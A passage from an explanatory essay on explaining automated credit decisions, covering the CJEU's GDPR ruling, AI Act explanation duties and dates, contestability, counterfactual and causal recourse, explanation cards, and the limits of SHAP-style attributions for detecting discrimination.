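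Most explanations are too incomplete for this test. "Your address counted against you" can be true, but it doesn't describe a procedure that anyone could follow to reproduce the score. The test could still apply to each claim separately, for example by checking whether a better address would have raised the score. But a company could then pass by making only a few vague claims. A criterion for truth therefore needs a second criterion for how much the explanation must cover, and the judgment leaves that to national courts.

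A program can measure some signs of intelligibility, such as the number of factors or the length of the sentences. These are weak measures, since Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that a formal sparsity score poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation. A better test would be the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, in which lay readers predict the result for a slightly different applicant. This also produces a number, but it depends on the readers, and somebody would have to decide what share of correct answers is enough.

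### Simple enough to read, complete enough to check

Before the ruling, Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU on the case, proposed a stricter standard. He wanted the information to be concise and easy to understand, but also complete enough for CK to check that there was an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He thought the agency did not have to disclose its algorithm, because people without technical expertise could not understand it.

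A commentary published by AlgoSoc (2024) pointed out that these demands are hard to meet together and considered several ways round the problem. The Advocate General had suggested showing the person anonymised examples of similar cases, but these may not be enough to verify the particular result. Companies might switch to simpler models. A human reviewer could make up for a poor explanation, but the commentary calls this a work-around, not a solution.

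How much the two demands conflict depends on the model. When there are only three factors and five numbers to add, a half-page explanation can be both easy to read and complete enough to check. A short explanation of a model with hundreds of interacting factors has to leave out most of what someone would need to reproduce the score. A counterfactual, such as that an address value of 30 would have been enough, is easy for the customer to understand, but she can check it only if someone runs the model again with that value.

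The judges did not adopt the Advocate General's test. They wrote that CK's right to check whether her personal data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15, the general right of access to one's data. That right helps her find a wrong date of birth, but not check whether the agency has described its rule honestly. The judgment requires the explanation to be true, through the words "actually applied", but does not expressly give CK a way to verify this.

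The judgment's section on trade secrets offers a partial remedy. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU found that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An expert working for the court could then run the real formula on CK's data and compare the result with what the agency told her, while CK received a short account in plain language. This would separate the two demands by giving each version to a reader who can use it. But the judgment provides for this route only when a company claims that information is protected, not simply because a formula is too complex for the person to check.

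### Evidence that could overturn the decision

The CJEU said the right's main purpose is to enable people to express their point of view and contest the decision. An explanation that CK fully understands may still give her no grounds to contest it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that gives a person a sufficient basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which aims at a better decision in future, and from justification, which concerns the use of the model as a whole. Developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable, while a person contesting a decision has to find the error in that decision.

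Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn this into mathematics. Let y be 1 if a person would in fact repay and 0 if not, and let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with data x. The lender accepts a certain risk by setting a threshold τ, so the decision that the data warrant, d(x), is approval if p(x) is above τ. The decision the lender actually makes, d̂(x̃), relies on a model's estimate of that probability and on the recorded data x̃, which may contain mistakes. This gives two grounds for contesting it:

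$$\text{normative: } \hat d(\tilde x)\neq y \qquad\qquad \text{epistemic: } \hat d(\tilde x)\neq d(x)$$

Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 90 per cent chance of repaying. If it refuses someone whose true chance is 95 per cent, the decision is epistemically contestable, because it breaks the lender's own rule. If it refuses someone whose true chance is 85 per cent but who would have repaid, the decision is only normatively contestable, because the lender followed its rule.

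Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations, even when combined with correct intuitions, may not show whether a particular decision is wrong. For example, a counterfactual explanation might show that the model refused an applicant who earns 30,000 euros but would have approved her at 30,100. If two such similar people ought to receive the same decision, the model has made a mistake, but the mistake may be the approval at 30,100 rather than the refusal at 30,000. The counterfactual shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions about LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around one person, and Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to determine the decision there.

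The result may even overstate what counterfactuals can show. Any rule with a cut-off separates some nearly identical people, so a very close counterfactual may just mean that the applicant narrowly missed a reasonable threshold. However, the proofs concern what an explanation establishes by itself. A suspicious explanation can still be a good reason to ask for a review, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept it as a starting point.

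They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- Incorrect data: the applicant proves that a recorded value is wrong and that the model would approve the correct one. For this, people need to see their data and try out a limited number of alternative inputs.
- Overruling evidence: the applicant supplies relevant facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay.
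- Predictive multiplicity: equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant. Retraining with a different random starting point can be enough to produce another model.

The third kind uses a formula to put a lower bound on the chance of error. If 70 of 100 equally good models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever decision is correct. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this person. This is a useful warning, but a weaker reason for reversal than the other two. The bound applies to a randomly chosen model, not to the refusal the applicant has already received, and most of the models agree with that refusal. It seems a better argument for having a person review the case.

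Huang and Grote also conclude that a counterfactual is an inefficient way to discover errors in data or computation, and they too want people to be able to query the model a limited number of times. In the invented case, the customer could ask for her score with a better address and then with a higher age value. The first change would raise her score three times as much as the second, which would expose the false claim of equal weighting. Repeated queries therefore make a decision easier to check than a short explanation does. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this access may reveal a company's proprietary information, and that training many models or reviewing extra evidence costs money. They reply that if a company can't support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions.

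The GDPR already covers part of Freiesleben and colleagues' list. The right of access lets people look for incorrect data, and the right to express a point of view lets them submit new facts. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR also supports access to test queries and figures on disagreement between models, but the CJEU has not ruled on either. Their definitions deliberately leave out ethical objections. CK might accept that her address predicts unpaid bills and still argue that an agency should not judge her by it. To make that argument, she needs to know that the agency used her address, and a truthful list of factors would be enough.

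Information alone does not guarantee a fair hearing either. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of failure that prevent people from challenging a decision, and argues that duties to explain address only the first, which is not knowing why the decision was made. The others include forums that set unrealistic standards or offer no effective remedy. CK's experience supports this, since in 2019 she had a final court decision in her favour but no authority was willing to enforce it.

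### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, adds two duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the leasing federation Leaseurope points out in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Under Article 13, the company that supplies a system (the provider) must inform the organisation that uses it (the deployer), and the system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets the person affected ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

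Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe how the duties could work together. A provider would supply explanations with instructions on how to interpret them, and the deployer would use these to write to the applicant. They also note that providers will rely heavily on technical standards, which the European standards bodies are still developing. Once the EU has published the references to these standards, a provider that follows them can presume it meets the legal requirements. Much of the work of making "interpret" and "appropriately" testable will therefore fall to the people who write the standards.

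Article 86 covers some cases that the GDPR right may miss, because the decision need not be fully automated. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on a system's output, even if a bank employee makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that "meaningful" should mean the same in both laws, and that an explanation should help people to recognise infringements and complain. BEUC campaigns for consumers, and the CJEU has not yet confirmed its reading, but the two laws' shared wording and purpose make it plausible.

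In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, so it falls under the Act's general starting date, which the law firm Cuatrecasas gives as 2 August 2026 in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. However, the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. The likeliest reading is that Article 86 has formally applied since August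 2026 but will have little practical effect until December 2027. Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, so someone could argue that it already works, but the list alone does not settle which systems count because the classification rules also contain exceptions.

If a lender's scoring system is already in use by December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Someone refused by a private lender in 2028 may therefore have no right under Article 86 if the lender uses an older system and an employee takes the final decision. The delay does not affect someone in CK's position, because her right comes from the GDPR.

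## Telling an applicant what to change: counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have been enough to get a refused applicant approved, which a list of reasons may not include. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000 and apply again.

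If her income rises to 55,000 dollars, the applicant can save 5,000 a year, so she expects to have the money and get the loan when she is 34. But the counterfactual describes someone aged 32 who earns 50,000 dollars and has exactly 14,000 in the account. By the time she reapplies, her age and income will both be different.

### What the applicant infers

Günther and colleagues list three inferences the applicant might draw and give a formal condition for each. Here x₀ is her current data, x_C is the suggested point, and t is the score needed for approval.

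- More is also enough: if a balance of 14,000 gets her the loan, so does 20,000. The condition, monotonicity, is that f(x_C + λe_j) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where e_j is one unit of feature j, here a dollar in the account.
- The advice survives other changes, such as getting two years older. For this there must be a box around x_C, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each feature, in which the bank approves everyone: f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u.
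- Similar people get similar advice. This requires a box around x₀ in which the bank refuses everyone now and would approve everyone after the same change: f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀).

None of these follows from the definition of a counterfactual, even when the search program finds the true nearest point. Suppose the model approves people under 33 with a balance between 14,000 and 15,000 dollars, and otherwise only people with at least 40,000. The nearest approved point for this applicant is a balance of 14,000. But the bank would refuse her if she had 16,000, or if she had 14,000 but was 34 years old. A 34-year-old man with her income and balance would need to raise his balance to 40,000.

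A training procedure can produce small pockets of approval like this one, even though no bank would write such a rule by hand. Günther and colleagues show an example from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, used here to predict income. Someone who worked even longer than the counterfactual suggested would lose the favourable prediction.

The definitions also conflict. If x_C is the nearest approved point, the bank refuses everyone closer to x₀. Any box around x_C contains some of those people, for instance someone with slightly less money in the account. When features vary continuously, the nearest approved point therefore can't have a box of approvals around it. A bank that wants its advice to stay valid after small changes has to recommend more than the minimum, so it can't use the usual formal criterion of the nearest approved point.

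### Which functions an explanation rules out

The applicant would be on safer ground if she knew something about the bank's model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues work out how much she needs to know before an explanation tells her anything beyond the prediction. Their test has four steps:

1. Take the class of all functions that the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows. This could be every continuous function, or every decision tree with at most three levels.
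2. Keep the functions that give her the score she received. This set is F_predict.
3. Of those, keep the functions for which the explanation she received is also correct. This set is F_explain.
4. Draw a random sample S of n people, and compare the lists of scores that the functions in each set could give them.

The explanation is informative if there is a chance above zero of drawing a sample for which F_explain allows fewer lists of scores than F_predict:

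$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\left(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\right)>0$$

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because almost any explanation rules out some function. For example, a decision tree's score is constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the slope is zero at her own data point can exclude trees that split exactly there, but she learns nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

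A counterfactual can fail the test in much the same way. Suppose the applicant knows only that the score varies continuously, and the bank tells her that it would approve x_C. For any function that gives her the right score and any finite sample of other people, almost certainly nobody in the sample has exactly the data x_C. One can therefore add a spike to the function that is high enough for approval at x_C and too narrow to change anyone's score in the sample. The new function fits the explanation, so the explanation hasn't ruled out any list of scores for the sample that was possible before.

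Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several methods, including anchors, which are rules such as "if the balance is under 5,000 and the age under 35, the bank refuses". A rule's precision is the share of the people it covers who receive the decision in the rule.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: the slope of the score at the person's data | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with a limited slope that cannot change arbitrarily fast; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
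| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100 per cent | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100 per cent | – | Decision trees of any depth |
| Any point with a different decision | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limited rate of change, if the bank reports the score at the point |
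| The exact nearest point | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The SHAP result holds even for additive models if each feature's term is a tree of unlimited depth. SHAP splits such a model's score perfectly among its features, but a term can have one value at a balance of exactly 4,000 dollars and a very different value at 4,001. The negative results in the table also hold if the applicant collects explanations for any finite number of people, though for anchors this requires that the rules do not overlap.

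If a counterfactual explanation gives the exact nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, the model must refuse everyone closer to her than that point. She then knows that a smaller change won't work, but not whether the model would approve her beyond that point, where her plan will take her. In practice, search programs can miss the nearest point, so a smaller change might still work.

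An informative explanation may still be of little use. A decision tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, and a counterfactual shows that at least one of them leads to approval. This is enough to pass the test for informativeness, but it hardly helps the applicant plan. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

It's not obvious that an explanation always needs to be informative in this formal sense either. The paper on explanation cards proves that monotonicity at a single point does not make a counterfactual informative. The points guaranteed approval form a line, and a random sample almost certainly contains nobody on it. But an applicant who will change nothing except her balance moves along that line, so the guarantee would be valuable to her. The test measures what an explanation reveals about randomly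 chosen people, while she wants to know about the few points she might reach herself.

The negative theorems show that the applicant can't be certain the bank's model has no spikes, but they don't show that a typical model has them. She might reasonably consider spikes unlikely, and Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the theory to future work. The bank, unlike her, can examine the model and tell her how fast the score can change.

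### From a limit on the score to a guarantee

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her score at the suggested balance of 14,000 dollars would be 0.58, that she needs 0.50, and that the score changes by at most 0.02 for each 1,000 dollar change in her balance. Her balance would have to change by at least 4,000 dollars for the score to fall by 0.08. If her age and income stay the same, the bank will approve her at any balance from 10,000 to 18,000 dollars. She could not work this out without knowing the score of 0.58, since the score at 14,000 dollars might be exactly 0.50 and leave no margin.

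If she also learns that her current score is 0.40, she can calculate a lower limit on the balance she needs. Raising the score by 0.10 takes at least 5,000 dollars, so no balance below 9,000 will be enough. The lowest sufficient balance must lie between 9,000 and 10,000 dollars, and the bank has asked her to save at least 4,000 more than necessary.

Her real plan is less secure because her income and age will change too. Suppose the limit of 0.02 per 1,000 dollars also applies to income, and that each year of age can move the score by 0.01. In the worst case, the extra 5,000 dollars of income lowers her score by 0.10 and the two years lower it by 0.02. Her score would then be 0.46, and the bank would refuse her again. She has to allow for a pay rise lowering her score because the limit restricts only the size of the change, not its direction. If the bank can guarantee that a higher income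 never lowers the score, her worst-case score is 0.56 and her plan is safe.

### Using SHAP values to choose a direction

An applicant who receives SHAP values instead of a counterfactual has to guess whether to increase or decrease each feature. Because SHAP values compare her with a reference population, a negative value for her balance does not show whether a slightly higher balance would raise or lower her score.

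Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers any method that meets two conditions: the features' numbers add up to the gap between the person's score and the average, and in an additive model, each feature's number depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the person's data.

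If the model can be any function made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent, every attribution is compatible with both a rising and a falling score near the applicant, because differences in the model's behaviour further away can always keep the attribution the same. In the worst case, someone who chooses a direction from the attribution alone does no better than by tossing a coin.

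Real models might avoid the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten neural networks for each dataset and tested whether a feature's attribution showed if increasing or decreasing that feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. On simple tabular data, methods that examine the model only near the input being explained, such as the plain gradient, could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of running the model repeatedly with changed values to see how the output changes.

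### When similar people get different advice

Similar people may receive very different counterfactuals even if the bank's rule is sensible. Suppose the bank approves anyone with an income of at least 60,000 dollars or a balance of at least 14,000, and an applicant is 10,000 dollars short on both. If she earned one dollar more, the smallest change that would get her approved would be a higher income, but if she instead had one dollar more in her account, it would be a higher balance.

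Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method that gives each person a single recommendation can avoid such jumps for every model. They require that whenever a person can make a change that would bring the result they want, the explanation points towards such a change. They also require robustness, which means that the recommendation changes continuously with the person's data. For some models, even quite simple ones, no such method can meet both requirements.

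A hypothetical lender illustrates the idea of the proof. It approves loans of up to 10,000 dollars and loans of 20,000 or more, but nothing in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most 6,000. An applicant who asks for 12,000 therefore has to ask for less, and one who asks for 18,000 has to ask for more. Between 14,000 and 16,000, either change can work. If the recommended change varies continuously with the amount requested, it must be zero somewhere between 14,000 and 16,000. An applicant who requests that amount and follows the recommendation will be refused again, although asking for less or for more could have worked.

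The conflict disappears if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that the bank also approves every input on the straight line between any two approved inputs. A weighted sum with a cut-off has this property, but many useful models do not. For those models, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse. This seems right for a refused applicant, because it matters more to her that the advice works than that her neighbour gets the same advice.

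They also suggest giving people several options. If the bank tells both near-identical applicants that about $10,000 more in either income or savings would be enough, their letters match again. The letters had differed because the method was required to return a single nearest point, which neither applicant had asked for.

### Improving the score or the chance of repayment

Changing one feature often changes others, so a counterfactual that changes one feature and holds the rest fixed can overstate what an applicant needs to do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 reaches only 200,000. Counterfactual explanations might give a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000 as sufficient.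 But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a pay rise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the balance, and the total reaches 225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000). The 25,000 rise in the first counterfactual is two and a half times as large as necessary.

Side effects can also cancel the benefit. In another of their examples, a farming team might move a rice paddy uphill because the predicted yield in a counterfactual is better at a higher altitude. The higher site is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the predicted result only if the changed features have no effect on other features. They propose causal recourse instead, a search for the easiest action that leads to approval once its effects on other features are included.

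Causal recourse is still designed only to change the bank's decision. The applicant with 4,000 dollars could borrow 10,000 from a friend for a week, reapply, and then return the money. Her score would rise as much as if she had saved the money, but she would be no more likely to repay the loan.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a better decision acceptance and a better underlying reality improvement. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict from symptoms and other data whether visitors have Covid. Cough drops may change the prediction, while a vaccination changes the actual risk. In the formulas below, do(a) means that the person carries out action a, Ŷ is the model's decision, Y is the real outcome (here, whether the applicant would repay), and γ is the required probability of success:

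$$\text{acceptance: } P(\hat Y=1\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a))\ge\gamma \qquad\qquad \text{improvement: } P(Y=1\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a))\ge\gamma$$

It is debatable which formula expresses the applicant's need. She asked for a loan, so she would probably choose acceptance. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup want improvement to come first, arguing that a lender who promises to honour advice that doesn't improve anything commits itself to wrong decisions. A loan she can't repay could also harm the applicant. König and colleagues add in a footnote that gaming a model is not necessarily bad, and may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable.

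Applicants also have a practical reason to care about improvement. Lenders retrain their models, and if many applicants borrow money for a week to raise their balance, a high balance will stop predicting repayment. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) simulates this process with invented data and with a causal model fitted to real data on college students' grades. In the college simulation, retraining the model after applicants followed the advice cut their acceptance rate by nearly 80 per cent if the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, but did not change it if the advice came from the improvement-focused method. The researchers deliberately made a sign of ability easier to change than a cause of it, so the simulation shows how badly such advice can fail but doesn't estimate how often it does.

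Even advice to change a real cause can fail in this way. In one of their examples, 55 per cent of job applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts them all. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor any public programming work, and advises them to get a degree. Only about 18 per cent of those who then get one are qualified, but the model can't distinguish them from other graduates. When these new graduates make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

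Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the model and the advice together. Their procedure calculates how people would respond to the advice, and how their responses would change both their records and their real outcomes. It then retrains the model on the result and repeats. They prove that, for a linear score, the process settles on a stable model if people do not respond too strongly. In their experiments, which included real credit data, accounting for causes produced models that gave people less reason to game them.

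All these methods require knowledge of causes, which lenders may not have. A bank's records may show that people with savings repay more often, but not whether the savings help them repay or whether careful people tend to both save and repay. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats limited causal knowledge as normal. It averages over many possible causal models, which gives the applicant a probability of success instead of a guarantee.

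### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also state which conclusions are safe to draw from it. Their explanation card states, in plain language, a counterfactual and the range of values for which it holds. The bank can work out this range because it has the model, whereas the applicant would have to guess. They also designed a card for SHAP values, intended for doctors.

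The loan example uses a decision tree and the South German Credit dataset, which records amounts in Deutschmarks. A program first finds a counterfactual for a refused applicant. Each split on the path to the counterfactual's leaf sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form a box in which the tree approves everyone. To find other people who can use the same advice, the program then shifts the box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the refused applicant's leaf.

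The card contains the following information:

- The bank refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. It suggests opening a savings account and saving 100 marks.
- The advice remains valid as long as the applicant has more than 100 marks in savings and does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
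- Similar applicants under 26.5 years of age, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, get the same decision and the same advice.

A second card, for a model that predicts income, shows why monotonicity is worth checking. The counterfactual is a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week. According to the card, the advice still holds if the person works longer hours. But it holds only if their education doesn't go beyond a master's degree, and few readers would have guessed that a doctorate might change the result.

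Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a box is informative for every continuous function. The applicant no longer has to assume that the model is simple, because the bank has checked the region that matters to her. If the box is tiny, the advice is of little use to her, but she can see this on the card.

She would learn from the German card that a new job may change the decision, but not which jobs would be a problem. The card gives an age limit for the group that receives the same advice, but not for the advice itself, so a 26-year-old who needs a year to save the money can't tell whether their next birthday matters. Deriving a box from the leaves is also easy only for a single tree. A bank that uses a random forest or a neural network would need another way to establish where its advice holds.

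The box also describes only the model in use today. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup say that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date, and a card could easily include an expiry date. Making sure that the advice leads to real improvement is harder. Anyone can borrow 100 marks and put them into a new account, so the German advice may stay valid and still have almost no effect on whether the applicant repays.

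Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on users, and they leave it to future studies to find out what people infer from explanations and whether the cards prevent mistakes. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and others as evidence that people find counterfactuals easier to understand when they cover a region instead of a single point. This supports the use of ranges, but a card also contains exceptions and a description of similar applicants, which may be too much for some readers. A good test would describe a plan like the applicant's, to save for two years while earning more, and ask people with and without a card whether the bank would have to approve the loan.

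## Finding out whether a model discriminates

An applicant who suspects that the bank refused her because she is a woman wants to know how the model treats women, and advice about saving more money does not tell her that. The bank may want to know the same before it starts using the model, and a court may have to decide it afterwards. This question is about groups of people, whereas most of the explanations described so far concern one person's score.

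### Features, proxies and outcomes

People who say that a model discriminates can mean different things:

- Use of a protected feature: the score changes when someone's recorded sex or race changes.
- Use of a proxy feature: the score depends on a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a loan rate that depends on the borrower's zip code, which can stand in for race.
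- Unequal outcomes: the model approves one group more often than another, whatever features it uses.

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage (El-Sharif, 2022, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods*). US lawyers similarly distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Proxies don't fit neatly into either category. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that some of them amount to direct discrimination. They propose separate tests for whether a feature can stand in for a protected characteristic (proxy capacity) and whether the model uses it that way (proxy use).

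Outcomes are the easiest to put into a formula. The measure called demographic parity requires equal approval rates, and analysts often express it as a ratio:

$$\text{parity}=\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{man})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

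Other measures can conflict with the parity ratio. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A model that predicts this perfectly approves only those people, so its parity ratio is 0.67 and it fails the four-fifths rule. Yet it satisfies equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. The lender could satisfy both measures by also approving 20 women who would default. But it would then approve a third of the women who would default and none of the men who would, so it would fail a measure that compares those two rates.

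An auditor who has chosen a fairness measure and knows each applicant's group can check the measure by counting. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, notes that researchers mostly demonstrate fairness statistically. Leblanc adds that even when a model is simple enough to read, reading it reveals only how it handles its features, which is not enough to certify that it is fair.

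Many researchers have used explanations to look for discrimination. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles and sorts their claims into seven types. These include claims that explanations reveal unfairness or its source, help to remove it, or make people feel fairly treated. A common way to look for unfairness is to run SHAP or LIME and check the importance score of the protected feature. According to Deck and colleagues, a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity, though some researchers have taken it as a guarantee.

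### A high attribution with equal outcomes

Suppose an employer wants to predict applicants' ability from a test that underrates women by one point and overrates men by one point. Let Y be an applicant's ability relative to the average, X₁ the test result, and X₂ the applicant's sex, coded as +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Half the applicants are women, and ability is unrelated to sex. The test result is then X₁ = Y − X₂, so a model that calculates X₁ + X₂ recovers everyone's ability exactly.

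Haufe and colleagues use the same equations, without the story, as one of their basic examples. They call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable. By itself, it contains no information about ability, but it improves the prediction by removing an error from the test result. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

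One applicant is a woman with an ability of 1, so her test result is 0 and her score is 0 + 1 = 1. Her SHAP values are easy to calculate because all the averages are zero.

| Features fixed at her values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Test result only | 0 |
| Sex only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing her sex raises the score by 1 whether we fix it first or second, and fixing her test result never changes the score, so sex receives +1 and the test result 0. Women and men have the same average score, and a man with her ability also scores 1, because his test result is 2 and the model subtracts 1. But an auditor would probably conclude from these values that the model gave her a point for being a woman and ignored her test.

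If the employer reacts to the SHAP value by deleting sex from the model, only the test result remains. The woman then scores 0 and the equally able man scores 2, so the attempt to remove discrimination has introduced it. Deck and colleagues describe several published methods that drop protected features once LIME detects that a model relies on them. They give a realistic case where this could do harm. Some students can afford training and repeated attempts at a college entrance test, so the same result may predict different things for different groups. A model that uses group membership may then treat people more fairly.

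Haufe and colleagues use the example to argue for a formal requirement, the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target, the true outcome that the model is trying to predict. With eⱼ for the number that feature j receives, the condition is

$$e_j\ \text{indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; x_j\not\perp y$$

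where the crossed-out symbol means "is not independent of". SHAP fails here because it gives sex a value of 1 although sex is independent of ability. LIME, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and counterfactual explanations also lack the property.

Switching to the conditional version of SHAP reduces the amount attributed to sex but does not bring it to zero. This version fills in the missing features with values from people who share the fixed ones. If ability is spread symmetrically around its average, knowing only this applicant's sex, or only her test result of 0, leaves the expected score at 0. Knowing both raises it to 1, so SHAP attributes half a point to each.

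Faithfulness scores would not reveal the problem either. Removing sex from the inputs makes the predictions worse, so a method that marks sex as important appears faithful. A readable model doesn't help much, since an auditor who sees the formula X₁ + X₂ could draw the same wrong conclusion without SHAP.

### Whether the attribution is wrong

A defender of SHAP can reply that SHAP's attribution is correct because the decision function depends on the applicant's recorded sex. Changing that entry while leaving her test result at 0 lowers her score from 1 to −1.

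This reply should be taken seriously, because an attribution describes the function, while the statistical association property concerns the function's relation to the world. A method can therefore lack the property and still be accurate about the model. Haufe and colleagues conclude instead from the example that it is unclear what people mean when they say that a model "uses" a feature. Changing the entry for sex alone moves the score by 2 points. But if the applicant had been a man with the same ability, the biased test would have given him 2 points and his score would still have been 1.

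The right comparison depends on the need. US law forbids lenders to consider sex, even to correct a biased measurement. The non-zero SHAP value is the right evidence for a lawyer who wants to know whether a credit model breaks that rule, although a list of the model's inputs would usually have been enough. The same value is misleading for a manager who wants to know whether the model puts women at a disadvantage.

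The property also has limits as a test for discrimination. It restricts only the features that a method marks as important, so a method that gave every feature an importance of zero would satisfy it. A feature can also pass because it predicts the outcome, even if the law forbids using it. If women in some population repay loans more reliably than men, sex is associated with repayment, but a lender still isn't allowed to charge men more. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

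### A zero attribution with unequal outcomes

The opposite failure can occur with only one permitted feature. Consider a lender whose applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B. It approves all applicants from a favoured postcode and no others, and 90 per cent of group A live there but only 10 per cent of group B. The lender's data include each applicant's group, but the formula doesn't use it, so standard SHAP gives the group a value of zero for every applicant. Yet the approval rates are 90 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B, a difference of 80 percentage points and a parity ratio of 0.11.

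SHAP is still useful here because it gives the postcode a value of +0.5 or −0.5, and an auditor who also knows who lives where can work out what is happening. In Weerts and colleagues' terms, the attribution is evidence of proxy use. Guessing a person's group from their postcode will be right 90 per cent of the time. This proxy capacity is a fact about the population, so no analysis of the formula alone could reveal it.

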